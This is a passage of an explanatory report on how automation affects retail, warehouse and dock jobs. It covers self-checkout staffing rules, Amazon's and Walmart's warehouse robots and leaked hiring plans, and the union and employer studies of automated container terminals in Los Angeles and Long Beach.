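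These observations can't rule out a loss of jobs. Employment could stay flat despite one if supermarkets would otherwise have grown, and a manager who can't fill vacancies may simply stop opening them. Two of the 22 cashiers and managers whom Moradi and colleagues interviewed described something close to this. One ran a small convenience store on a military base and asked for a replacement when an employee retired, but got a self-checkout machine instead. At a health-food shop, the company cut the budget for staffing the tills after installing kiosks, but no worker lost hours, because the shop had never found enough people to use the old budget.

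### The attendant's job

The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats overseeing self-checkout as one of a cashier's duties, so attendants don't appear in the statistics as a new occupation. Shops also mostly use existing staff as attendants. Everyone Moradi and colleagues interviewed had worked both at the kiosks and on ordinary lanes in the same shop.

Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 people across 15 states. They recruited ten for the first round through a workers' rights group and an online forum for retail workers, then twelve for the second through a Facebook advertisement, in case the first group was unusually hostile to the machines. The two groups gave similar accounts.

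A self-checkout attendant may have several customers waiting at once for an age check, a discount or help with a frozen machine, while a cashier on a lane serves one at a time. Nearly every conversation an attendant has with a customer starts with a problem. Attendants also have to watch for theft, which sets them against customers they still have to be pleasant to. Some cope by blaming the machine. Others disguise the watching as exaggerated helpfulness, such as offering assistance to someone who seems to be skipping items.

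The kiosks also made work in the ordinary lanes harder for cashiers. Customers with a few items went to the machines, and those with full trolleys stayed with the cashier, who had more to lift and often nobody to help with the bagging. The rise in the average purchase at the Korean counters fits this account. Several attendants preferred standing by the kiosks to working a lane, but others found it dull when no customers needed them.

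The interviews can't show how common any of this is, but Eom and Schneider also have survey data. Their Harvard research group, the Shift Project, surveys hourly workers at large retail and food chains, and 14,778 of them answered questions about both self-checkout and staffing. In shops with self-checkout, 29 percent of workers said there were always too few people to get the work done, compared with 23 percent in shops without it. Including workers who answered "often" raises the shares to 61 and 52 percent. Workers in shops with self-checkout were also 14 percent more likely to say that customers rarely or never treated them with respect, and 12 percent more likely to report frequent bullying by customers.

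Workers in shops with kiosks report more understaffing, but the kiosks may not be the cause. The project recruits respondents through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and its comparison adjusts for workers' age, pay, schedule and similar characteristics but not for their employer. Understaffing varies widely by company, with 47 percent of workers at the pharmacy chain CVS saying their shop was always understaffed, against 3 percent at the grocer Trader Joe's. Chains that run their shops with few staff may also be more likely to install kiosks. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that kiosks free workers for other tasks. If they reliably did, workers in shops with kiosks should report less understaffing, not more.

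### Theft, and shops that changed their minds

Target, Walmart, Safeway and Dollar General have all reduced self-checkout or removed it from some shops. Eom and Schneider report that the companies mainly give customer satisfaction as the reason, while Moradi and colleagues report that they often cite theft and other losses.

According to the California bill, which has the most specific figures on theft, nearly 7 percent of self-checkout transactions involved goods that the customer didn't fully pay for, compared with 0.32 percent at staffed lanes. Losses were 3.5 percent of sales at self-checkout and 0.21 percent at staffed lanes. The City of Long Beach (2025) cites a survey of 93 retailers in several countries, in which self-checkout accounted for 20 to 25 percent of all losses. Supporters of regulation chose both sets of figures to make their case, and some of the losses are honest mistakes,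 such as a case of water forgotten under the trolley.

If the bill's figures are right, though, extra losses would offset much of what the machines save. In the earlier example, one attendant with six machines replaces three cashiers, so the shop saves two wages, or about $32 an hour at the median cashier's wage of $15.81. If each machine takes $200 an hour, the extra losses come to 3.29 percent of $1,200, or about $39. The shop does somewhat better than this comparison suggests, because stolen goods cost it less than their shelf price and a cashier costs it more than the wage. The difference is still small enough that a chain could reasonably decide either way. A chain that can't find cashiers has a further reason to keep the machines.

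Cashierless shops were meant to remove both the cashier and the need for customers to scan their items. The best-known system, Amazon's Just Walk Out, uses cameras and sensors to record what shoppers take and charges their accounts when they leave. In 2024 the technology news site *The Information* reported that about 1,000 people in India had manually reviewed roughly 70 percent of the system's transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that people were watching shoppers remotely and described the work as ordinary data labelling for an AI system.

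Some of the checkout work at Amazon's cashierless shops had moved to another country, and the shops still employed people to stock shelves and answer questions. Amazon announced in 2024 that it would remove the cashierless system from its Fresh supermarkets. Cashierless shops have had little visible effect on cashier employment so far, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't mention them among its reasons for the projected decline in cashier jobs.

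### Rules on staffing

Unions have been trying to limit self-checkout by law for several years. In 2019 the Oregon branch of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, proposed a ballot measure that would have limited each grocery store to two self-checkout machines. The measure never reached the ballot, as Rosenquist and Stilley (2026) note in *From Long Beach to Providence*. California had already banned the sale of alcohol at self-checkout in 2011.

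Long Beach, a city near Los Angeles, adopted the first general staffing rule. Its council approved the rule on 12 August 2025 and it took effect on 21 September, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2025). Larger grocery and drug stores there must have one employee for every three kiosks and open a staffed lane before they open any machine. They must also limit self-checkout to 15 items and exclude locked goods and anything that needs an age check, according to LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation*. Two other Californian cities and one state have followed.

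| Place | In force from | Staffing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach | 21 September 2025 | One employee watching every three machines, plus a staffed lane |
| Costa Mesa | 20 April 2026 | Same |
| Santa Ana | 18 June 2026 | Same |
| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | One staffed lane for every three machines |

Under Long Beach's staffing rule, a shop running six self-checkout machines needs two attendants and at least one cashier. A Rhode Island shop with six machines needs two cashiers on lanes, and any employee it assigns to watch the machines can have no other duties. Rhode Island's rule covers only grocery stores and doesn't apply between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. or in an emergency. A first violation there brings a warning, and later fines can't exceed $500 a day. In Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, penalties can reach $1,000 per employee per day.

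The sponsors of Rhode Island's bill openly cited jobs as a reason to limit self-checkout. State representative Megan Cotter said stores use the machines to cut staff and hours, which pushes cashiers into part-time work and onto public benefits (Rhode Island Legislature, *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed*, 2026). Supporters of the Long Beach rule focused more on theft. Derek Smith of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents grocery employees, told LAist that some workers were watching five or six machines at once, which invited theft and frustrated customers who needed help. A Rhode Island labour group also cited theft, pointing to $244 million in losses in 2022, according to the trade news site Payments Dive, but that figure covers theft from the state's retailers in general.

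Grocers reply that the theft argument is a pretext. Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association told LAist that most employers discourage staff from intervening in a theft, so extra attendants won't prevent many thefts. He also expects longer waits and higher prices. Attendants can't stop a determined thief, but they can catch honest mistakes and deter people who steal only when nobody is looking.

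Long Beach's experience so far supports the grocers' argument about convenience. A city memo from August 2026 summarises interviews with managers and company representatives covering 13 affected stores. Donegan (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Coffee* that ten had closed their self-checkout lanes completely and the others had restricted them. Managers complained about the item limit and the list of banned goods, and said that queues were longer. Some companies said the rule would influence whether they open more stores in the city.

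The closures are to be expected from the earlier arithmetic. When each attendant oversees three machines instead of six, the saving on six machines falls from about $32 an hour to $16, before accounting for any change in theft.

It is less clear whether the rule has created jobs. Union representatives told the city that it had lightened their members' workload and made stores safer, and several managers reported more staff around the checkouts. But a shop that closes its kiosks can either add cashiers or let the queues grow, and the memo reports both. It relies on impressions from the stores and doesn't count staff or hours. Costa Mesa's council plans to review its own rule's effects in 2027, according to the City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance*.

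Such laws have a longer history at petrol stations. New Jersey banned self-service pumps in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, partly to protect jobs. Between 1977 and 1992, fewer than 5 percent of pumps under a ban were self-service, compared with about 70 percent elsewhere, according to Basker and colleagues. Based on their estimate of the labour that self-service saves, the bans may have preserved about one in four attendant jobs at those stations.

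A statewide rule for California has made less progress. Senate Bill 442 would require a staffed lane, a 15-item limit and attendants with no other duties. It would not set a number of machines per attendant, and it would leave stricter city rules in place. The Senate passed it by 26 votes to 10 in June 2025. Opponents included Republican senator Kelly Seyarto, who told colleagues that he wanted people to have jobs but also wanted to afford groceries, LAist reported. An Assembly committee postponed its hearing on 29 August 2025, the last action listed in LegiScan's *CA SB442*, and the bill was still pending in mid-2026.

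In October 2026 a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one cashier for every three self-checkout kiosks in grocery and drug stores, according to Hughes (2026) in *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*. Similar proposals were pending at the time in Massachusetts, Ohio, New York City and Anaheim, while bills in Connecticut and Washington had died when their legislatures adjourned.

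## Warehouse workers and robots

When people shop online, the work of finding and packing their goods moves from the shop to a warehouse. Amazon is the best-documented case of how robots change that work. It employs about 1.2 million people in the US, more than any company except Walmart. It also has well over a million robots worldwide (Koetsier, 2026, *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*).

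Until 2012, Amazon's warehouse workers walked the aisles and fetched products from tall shelves, sometimes with a printed list. That year Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company that made squat wheeled robots, according to BloombergQuint. It then redesigned its warehouses so that the robots brought the shelves to the workers. This removed most of the walking but left the reaching, gripping and checking, which Amazon is now trying to automate.

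### From the truck to the trailer

Amazon's warehouse in Kent, Washington, opened in 2016 and can handle more than a million items a day with about 3,500 workers. *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026), an article on the trade news site Supply Chain Dive, describes how goods move through it.

Staff unload goods from trucks onto a conveyor belt. Stowers then put the goods into storage, standing at workstations where they take items out of plastic bins and place them on mobile shelving units called pods. Robots called Hercules lift the pods and carry them around a fenced area that people normally stay out of.

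When a customer orders something, a Hercules brings the right pod to a picker. A projector lights up the part of the pod that holds the item, and the picker moves the item to a bin. The bin then travels to the packing area, where single-item and multi-item orders follow separate automated paths. One machine there measures each item and applies just enough wrapping. A person packs the multi-item orders, with software indicating the box size and a dispenser supplying the tape.

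At Kent, employees then take the packages to the loading dock. Other Amazon warehouses have automated more of this stage. A robotic arm called Robin lifts finished packages off a conveyor and sets them on small mobile robots. Another arm, Cardinal, uses suction to pick a package of up to 50 pounds from a pile, reads the label and places it in the correct cart, according to Amazon. Proteus, a mobile robot that can work outside the fences, moves the carts.

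People still load most trailers. Fitting boxes of many shapes into a limited space is difficult for a robot. FedEx is expanding its use of robots that load trailers, while UPS and DHL use robots for unloading.

Amazon also has a plan to automate the last sorting and loading step, at the delivery stations where drivers collect their parcels. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes an internal document on the plan, called Project Tetromino. The plan includes a $103 million pilot in 2028, five more sites in 2029 and ten in 2030, according to *亚马逊(AMZN.US)仓储自动化再提速* (金融界, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Each site would handle about 2.5 times as many packages as a current one. Amazon disputes the costs and dates and calls the project an early concept.

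| Step | Worker | What robots and machines do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Dock worker | Conveyors move the goods; some carriers use unloading robots | Most unloading at Kent |
| Stowing | Stower | Hercules brings the pod; Vulcan fills some shelves at a few sites | Placing most items |
| Picking | Picker | Hercules brings the pod; a light marks the item | Taking out most items |
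| Packing | Packer | Machines wrap some items and dispense tape | Orders with several items |
| Sorting | Sorter | Robin and Cardinal move and sort packages | Damaged or mislabelled packages |
| Loading | Loader | Proteus moves carts | Stacking the trailer |

Picking and stowing are two of the most common jobs in an Amazon warehouse, so the robots that could take them over matter most for employment. Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, can do both. In late 2025 it worked in only a couple of warehouses and handled only the top and bottom shelves of each four-shelf pod, according to *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025). People have to stretch or bend to reach those shelves, so Vulcan takes over the most tiring part of the job first. Amazon says another robotic arm, Sparrow, can handle more than 200 million different products.

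The range of products also makes the work hard to automate. Church reports in *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout* that Amazon's engineers meet weekly to watch videos of their robots failing. One robot squeezes yoghurt pouches too hard, and another picks up one shampoo bottle and knocks down ten. A person also has to step in when an item is damaged, lacks correct information or ends up in the wrong place.

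The figure of a million robots is therefore a poor measure of how much of the work Amazon has automated. As BTW Media points out, it combines machines that do very different jobs. Hercules replaces walking, while Sparrow and Vulcan replace work done by hand. The number of machines of the second kind is rising, though, and in July 2026 Amazon said that it would more than double its robotic arms within the year.

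Some of these machines fail. In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a set of robotic arms that picked, stowed and consolidated packages at one workstation. Its chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, told staff that the new systems were "not experiments". Four months later Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). The company says it will keep using the underlying technology.

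### The plan to avoid 600,000 hires

In October 2025 The New York Times published figures from internal Amazon documents. The company's automation team expected robots to let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 US workers by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it packs and delivers, according to Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*. Executives told the board in 2024 that automation could keep the US workforce at its current size while sales doubled by 2033, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team's goal was to automate 75 percent of operations.

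The figure of 600,000 avoided hires is half what simple arithmetic gives. At today's productivity, Amazon would need another 1.2 million workers to double its sales, so keeping the workforce at 1.2 million would avoid 1.2 million hires. The planners probably counted only some of the workforce, or expected part of the productivity gain to come without new robots.

Amazon's most advanced warehouse, which opened in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024 with about 1,000 robots, was the model for the plan. According to the documents, it employed about 25 percent fewer people that year than it would have needed without the new systems. GeekWire reports that Amazon expected to need about half as many once it installed more robots in 2026. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027.

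Brady has said that Shreveport created about 2,500 new roles. If that is the whole workforce, and the new systems reduced it by 25 percent, the warehouse would otherwise have needed about 3,330 people, so Amazon avoided about 830 hires there. At 40 warehouses of that size, Amazon would avoid about 33,000 hires with 25 percent fewer workers, or about 67,000 with half as many. It would therefore have to avoid most of the 160,000 hires outside the 40 new sites.

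Before the leak, the investment bank Morgan Stanley had estimated that the new warehouses would save Amazon $2 billion to $4 billion a year by 2027. When its analysts used the 160,000 figure, the saving rose to as much as $10 billion, or $62,500 for each worker Amazon would avoid hiring. At that rate, the bank's earlier estimate corresponds to 32,000 to 64,000 workers, nearly the same range as the Shreveport calculation. Both calculations are rough, but they suggest that Amazon's known building plans support a number well under half of the one in the documents.

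Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy. A spokesperson pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, said the company has a record of putting savings from automation into new jobs, such as those at delivery hubs in rural areas. Brady called the ten-year forecast speculation. He had earlier told Del Rey that a warehouse with 1,000 employees could have 1,000 or more in the future, because more robots would mean more orders, more errors for people to fix and more machines to maintain. Church reports that Brady, when asked more recently, declined to guarantee that all the jobs would remain.

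Brady's account of Shreveport and the leaked one can both be true. The warehouse added about 2,500 jobs, because every job in a new warehouse is new, but it needed fewer people than an older design would have for the same work. The seasonal hires are weaker evidence on either side, because most of these jobs end after the holidays. Amazon raised the number of seasonal hires to 300,000 for 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). A company that needs extra capacity for only a few weeks has good reason to hire people, since a robot bought for December would stand idle for much of the year.

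### Why an avoided hire is not a layoff

Amazon's leaked plan was to avoid adding workers, which does not require dismissing anyone. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) is typical of press summaries of the leak in describing this as replacement. No warehouse employee would get notice or severance pay, and the people who missed out on a job would probably never know it.

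The loss is as hard to see locally as it is in the official statistics. When Amazon announced a robotic warehouse and delivery station in Virginia Beach in 2023, the governor welcomed about 1,000 full-time jobs. A town that gains jobs from a robotic site has no direct way to tell how many an older type of warehouse might have brought.

Avoiding new hires can also shrink an existing workforce through attrition. Some Amazon teams once warned that the company could run out of people to hire, partly because warehouse workers quit or lost their jobs so quickly, according to Del Rey. With turnover that high, a manager who installs robots in an existing warehouse can shrink its staff within months by leaving vacancies open. These losses don't show in Amazon's total workforce if growth at another site offsets them.

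The recent Amazon layoffs that made the news affected office staff. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, roughly 4 percent of its corporate workforce. A year later it cut just under 1,000 more white-collar jobs, mainly in the division that runs its main website, according to *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

The 160,000 figure would overstate the job losses if the robots caused much of Amazon's growth. A saving of 30 cents is 1.5 percent of the price of a $20 item. Even if Amazon passed all of it on to customers, each 1 percent cut in price would have to raise sales by nearly 9 percent to bring back 160,000 jobs, or 13 percent of Amazon's US workforce. Shoppers are unlikely to respond that strongly to price alone. They might respond more to speed, since Amazon says its newer warehouses process orders up to 25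 percent faster, but some of the extra sales would come from other retailers.

### Tracy and the headcount in 2026

Robots and jobs have grown together at an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, which opened in 2023 with about 1,000 employees and now has more than 3,000, alongside hundreds of robots. Amazon attributes the growth to higher demand, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, a Swedish article based on a visit by Business Insider.

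The Tracy warehouse has kept hiring despite its robots, but a new warehouse starts part-empty and adds staff as it fills, so its growth doesn't show how many people the robots replace. The site's manager, Mohammed Khan, said that one Robin arm does about as much sorting as two to seven people did by hand. Amazon also says its newer, more automated warehouses are about 25 percent more productive than older ones, so they need about 20 percent fewer people for the same volume. The leaked documents give a similar figure for Shreveport, 25 percent fewer. Asked whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own, Khan said he couldn't predict it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

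Amazon's company-wide figures look like the start of the plan. The company had 1,575,000 employees worldwide at the end of March 2026, only 1 percent more than a year earlier, while the number of items it sold rose 15 percent, according to its first-quarter results (Amazon (2026)). Headcount has stayed between 1,546,000 and 1,578,000 since the end of 2024.

Robots can't account for all of the gap between growth in items sold and growth in Amazon's employee count. The employee count includes office staff, whom Amazon was cutting, and leaves out contractors and temporary workers. The items sold include digital products, which need no warehouse. Without the 14,000 corporate layoffs, the employee count would have grown by about 2 percent instead of 1, still far below the growth in items.

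Amazon's warehouses now employ fewer people on average than at any time in the past 16 years, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that Del Rey cites. This is partly because Amazon has opened many small delivery buildings, which never needed large staffs.

### Floor monitors, technicians and engineers

Stalled robots create work inside the warehouse. At Kent, employees called amnesty floor monitors restart them and clear obstructions from the fenced area. Elsewhere, workers do this alongside their usual jobs. Gregory Moss, who sorts, stows and counts goods at an Amazon warehouse in California, is one of 25 to 30 people on his shift who wear a vest that signals to the robots, according to Amazon. When he walks onto the floor to pick up a fallen item, nearby robots slow down or change their route.

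If Moss's warehouse has as many workers per shift as a large site usually does, only a small share of them wear vests. Like self-checkout attendants, the vest-wearers handle what the machines can't. Existing staff often do this as an extra duty, so it adds fewer jobs than there are vests.

The better-paid new roles are in maintenance and engineering. Amazon says its newer warehouses have about 30 percent more skilled jobs in areas such as engineering, maintenance and reliability. Brady told Del Rey that jobs fixing and managing robots pay better than the average warehouse job. Some staff at Tracy have gone on to technical courses in maintenance and robotics, while others now monitor the robots and clear stoppages.

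A 30 percent rise in skilled technical jobs can still be a small number of jobs. Suppose an older warehouse has 3,000 employees, 150 of them in skilled technical jobs. A newer one would need about 2,400 people for the same volume, 195 of them technical staff. That is 45 more technical jobs and 645 fewer others, or one new technical job for about every 14 other jobs lost. If the older warehouse had 300 technical staff, the ratio would be about one to eight.

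The new jobs don't all go to former pickers either. A picker has to finish technical training before taking a maintenance job, and Amazon can also recruit people who are already qualified. Other new jobs are far from the warehouses. Amazon designs, tests and builds robots at a 350,000-square-foot site in Westborough, Massachusetts, according to *Meet the growing army of Amazon robots working alongside humans* (Schwartz, 2025). A warehouse worker in Louisiana would have to move to take a job there.

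In October 2025 Amazon announced a $2.5 billion education and training programme to help prepare at least 50 million people for the future of work. That is about $50 a person, which might pay for an online course but is far less than the cost of training a robot technician. The amount per person could be much larger if the programme reaches far fewer people. Its effect on warehouse workers depends on how many participants Amazon draws from its own warehouses.

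### Walmart's trouble with robots

Walmart, the only American company with more employees than Amazon, has spent billions of dollars automating its warehouses. Tangermann (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *Walmart Running Into Trouble*, writes that Walmart's robots have struggled even to take an item out of a cardboard box and package it for a customer. After trying several robotics companies, Walmart chose small wheeled robots for more than a dozen warehouses. These robots can't remove large, heavy products such as bags of dog food, and they often break down.

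Walmart's executives still expect to employ fewer warehouse workers and to move many of the rest into managing and repairing robots. For now that is expensive, and people at Walmart told the Journal that the company pays the mechanical and electrical engineers at its automated warehouses more in total than the unskilled workers there. If an engineer is paid twice as much as an unskilled worker, the engineers' total pay is higher at any site with more than one engineer for every two unskilled workers.

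In the employment formula, Walmart's labour savings are smaller than it hoped and the number of new technical jobs is high, so jobs disappear more slowly. For the same reasons, the robots save Walmart little money, which fits the definition of a so-so technology, at least until they break down less often. If most of the new payroll goes to trained engineers, a displaced picker is less likely to get one of the new jobs than the executives' description implies.

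The supermarket chain Kroger wrote off $2.6 billion after its automated network for filling online orders failed to pay off. Kroger's losses, Walmart's experience and the short life of Blue Jay are reasons to doubt the leaked timetable. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because Amazon already operates a million robots and its newer warehouses need fewer people per order.

### Do robots make the work safer?

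Amazon presents its robots partly as a safety measure, which is plausible because robots that carry shelves save workers miles of walking each day, and robots that lift 50-pound packages spare their backs. Amazon's rate of recordable injuries fell 43 percent over the past six years, according to Koetsier, and the company credits part of the drop to Proteus, a robot that can haul nearly 900 pounds.

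But robots also change how fast people work. When robots bring shelves to pickers, pickers lose the rest they got while walking between items. Del Rey reports that Amazon at times raised its targets for pickers and stowers after installing robots. The higher targets may have increased the risk of muscle and joint injuries from fast, repetitive movement.

Reveal, a news outlet run by the Center for Investigative Reporting, examined records from 28 Amazon warehouses in 16 states. Serious injuries were more than twice as common as the warehousing industry average, and warehouses with robots reported more injuries than those without, according to Fortune (2019). One of the warehouses where Reveal linked robots to safety problems was in Tracy, though it can't have been the one that opened there in 2023. Amazon said comparisons with other companies were misleading because it records even minor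 injuries.

That reply applies to the comparison with the industry, but it applies to the comparison between Amazon's own warehouses only if the robotic sites recorded injuries more carefully than the others. Another explanation is that Amazon put robots in its busiest warehouses, where workers might have been hurt more often anyway. A difference-in-differences comparison of warehouses with and without robots could separate this from the effect of the robots.

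Amazon's 43 percent fall in its injury rate covers the whole company, so it doesn't show whether robots were responsible. Better training, lower targets or a different mix of buildings could also have caused it. The rate also started high. If a rate twice the industry average fell by 43 percent while the average stayed the same, it would still be about 14 percent above the average. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the 43 percent and the industry comparison measure different kinds of injury.

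### Shipping clerks and hand packers to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for warehouse occupations are much milder than Amazon's internal plans, but they still include large losses in two occupations.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Jobs in 2035 | Change | Median pay in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 827,700 | 765,000 | −62,800 (−7.6%) | $45,260 |
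| Hand packers and packagers | 555,500 | 528,000 | −27,500 (−5.0%) | $36,280 |

Clerks are paid more than packers but lose a larger share of their jobs. Much of a clerk's work is recording what comes in, what goes out and where it is, which scanners and software can do as the goods move. Boxes with several different items still have to be packed by hand, and because hand packers are paid less, replacing them with machines saves less money.

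These two occupations cover only part of the warehouse workforce. The bureau counts most people who pick and stow separately, as stockers and order fillers. That category is not among the 30 with the largest projected declines, the smallest of which is 13,200 jobs, so the bureau expects the number of pickers and stowers to grow or fall only slightly over a period in which Amazon's planners hoped to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people.

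The two forecasts don't directly contradict each other. Amazon's planners expected to keep their US workforce the same size, which would leave the national number of pickers roughly unchanged if other companies did the same. But if robots like Vulcan learn to handle all four shelves, and the bureau has based its projection on years when robots handled none, its forecast for pickers could be as far off as its old one for meter readers.

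## Dockworkers and automated container terminals

Many of the goods in American warehouses reach the country by sea in containers that dockworkers move from ship to truck or train. Two unions represent most of these workers: the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) on the West Coast and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) on the East and Gulf coasts. Each negotiates a coastwide contract that limits the machines employers may use and sets how many people must work alongside them.

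### From the ship to the gate

At a conventional terminal, lashers unfasten the rods that secure the containers to the ship. A crane operator in a cab high above the quay lifts each container off. Workers on the quay remove the cones, locking pins at the container's corners, and a driver tows the container into the yard, where another crane operator stacks it. When a truck comes to collect it, a clerk at the gate checks the truck and the container, and a yard crane lowers the container onto the trailer.

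Terminals usually automate the gate before the yard because gate automation is cheap. The table shows how many ports had each kind of machine in June 2023, according to *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report to Congress. The table covers the ten largest American container ports and ten of the world's largest foreign ones.

| Worker | Machine | US ports | Foreign ports |
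|---|---|---|---|
| Ship crane operator | Crane operated from another location | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Yard driver | Driverless vehicle | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Yard driver and yard crane operator | Automated straddle carrier, which both carries and stacks | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Yard crane operator | Automated gantry crane | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gate clerk | Cameras and radio tags | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

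These figures overstate how common automation is, because a port counts if even one of its terminals has the machine. Automated equipment handles only about 4 percent of the world's container capacity, according to an estimate in the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024).

At an automated gate, cameras and radio tags identify the truck and the container, and a clerk in an office checks the record. One terminal operator told GAO that its clerks used to deal in person with nearly 5,000 trucks a day. A few ports and operators said automated gates had removed many gate jobs, while others had kept their clerks.

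The larger savings are in the yard. Software moves the stacking cranes, and a person takes over by remote control for the last few inches when a crane loads a truck. LAist reported that four people can control all 48 yard cranes at once at Long Beach Container Terminal (LBCT). Driverless vehicles at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach have replaced many drivers, but clerks now have more machines to oversee.

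Machines have taken over the least work on the ship. Lashing is among the hardest and most dangerous jobs on the docks, and a loaded ship is much less predictable than a fenced yard. CBS News describes LBCT and two Los Angeles terminals, TraPac and APM Terminals' Pier 400, as the only fully automated terminals in the US. That description fits the movement of containers in the yard, but the terminals still employ lashers, ship crane operators, clerks and mechanics.

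### Los Angeles and Long Beach: more hours, fewer per container

The neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach form the country's largest container complex. Two of their terminals introduced automated equipment, TraPac in 2014 and LBCT in 2016. In 2022, with the West Coast contract about to expire, the union and the employers each paid for a study of these two terminals.

The Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), the employers' association, commissioned *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022) to examine hours of work. The ILWU paid for *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022), a study by the non-profit research group Economic Roundtable.

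| | Nacht and Henry | Flaming and Burns |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Employers | Union |
| Period | 2015 compared with 2021 | 2020 and 2021 |
| Measure | Paid union hours, without mechanics and guards | Full-time-equivalent jobs, based on hours per container and the balance of work between ship and shore |
| Comparison | Conventional terminals at the same two ports | The work the two terminals would have needed without automation |
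| Result | Hours rose 31.5%, against 13.9% at the other terminals | 572 jobs a year lost |

AJOT's *Do automated LA and Long Beach container terminals generate more work* reports that an ILWU official accused the employers' study of hiding job losses. The study's figures do imply a loss relative to the 2015 rate of work. From 2015 to 2021, the number of containers at the two automated terminals more than doubled while paid hours rose only 31.5 percent, so each container took at least 34 percent less labour.

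The two terminals handled about 9 percent of the ports' containers in 2013. If they also used 9 percent of the 19.5 million hours that dockworkers at the two ports work in a typical year, they used about 1.75 million hours. Doubling the volume would have required another 1.75 million hours, but the terminals added only about 550,000. The difference of 1.2 million hours equals about 600 full-time jobs, which is within the Economic Roundtable's range of 572 to 627, as reported by the UCLA Labor Center. The match is partly luck because the inputs come from different years, but the employers' own figures point to a loss of about that size.

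The Labor Center estimates the job loss at 4.4 to 4.8 percent of about 13,000 dockworkers. Many of them work part-time, so the loss of 572 full-time jobs is closer to 6 percent of the 19.5 million hours of work.

The effect on jobs depends partly on where the additional containers would have gone without automation. The two automated terminals' share of the ports' traffic doubled, to 18 percent, and Flaming and Burns found that most of the gain came from conventional terminals in the same ports. A container that moved to an automated terminal required at least a third less work. The conventional terminals are therefore a poor comparison group because, like the rival firms in Restrepo's objection, they lost business to the automated ones.

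Nacht and Henry reply that the two ports have almost no room to expand and would lose cargo to Canada and the East Coast without automation. The automated terminals handled 44 percent more containers per acre than the others. A Pacific Maritime Association fact sheet (2025) repeats the 44 percent but leaves out "per acre". If Nacht and Henry are right, some of the hours at the automated terminals are a productivity effect that the union's study leaves out. In 2022 they described the ports as effectively full, but both ports reported record monthly volumes in September 2026, so the limit was further off than they suggested. Some of that growth may have come from the automated terminals.

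The employers' comparison also leaves out mechanics, the main group that automation adds, which makes the growth in hours look smaller. Starting in 2015 probably makes the growth look larger, because hours may have been unusually low that year, when TraPac already had some automated equipment and LBCT was still rebuilding. The final year, 2021, was a record for imports, and the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* notes that rising or falling trade can outweigh the effect of automation on jobs.

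The ILWU has also estimated that two-thirds of the longshore jobs at LBCT disappeared, a figure the terminal would not confirm to LAist. The estimate seems inconsistent with rising total hours at the two terminals, unless the union meant jobs per container or only the jobs in the yard.

A third study, by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation, simulated ten more years of automation at the two ports. Even assuming that machines raised productivity by 10 percent, it found 3,480 to 6,450 fewer jobs than without automation, depending on how much of the vulnerable work the machines took over. The UCLA Labor Center, which summarises the study, notes that some ports elsewhere became 7 to 15 percent less productive after automating.

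### Sydney, Shanghai and the American interviews

The Patrick terminal in Sydney introduced automated straddle carriers in 2014, and within two years its workforce fell from 436 to 213, or 51 percent. Labour per container fell by a similar percentage in California. Much of the difference in staff numbers between the two cases may be due to container volume, which more than doubled at the Californian terminals, although the Sydney figures don't include volume.

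Shanghai's Yangshan terminal has 130 driverless vehicles and 120 automated yard cranes. Its executives say that automation reduced labour costs by 70 percent, but staff numbers may have fallen by more or less than that.

Automation may displace fewer people in parts of Europe. One industry representative told GAO that terminals there automate because they can't find enough workers. Rotterdam has had automated equipment since 1993.

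GAO found too little data on the effects of port automation to support broad conclusions. It relied on interviews with 34 port authorities, terminal operators, equipment suppliers, unions and others. A few expected fewer jobs, and a few said automation had let them expand and employ at least as many people as before.

Drawing on the operators' own accounts, GAO describes two unnamed American terminals where automation affected jobs differently. One operator built an automated terminal on undeveloped land next to its existing site. The new terminal needed fewer people per container, but the expansion created hundreds of jobs. The other operator spent ten years converting its existing terminals into a single automated one. Its capacity doubled, and it gained skilled jobs but lost longshore jobs. Its total labour costs still rose, partly because it handled more cargo.

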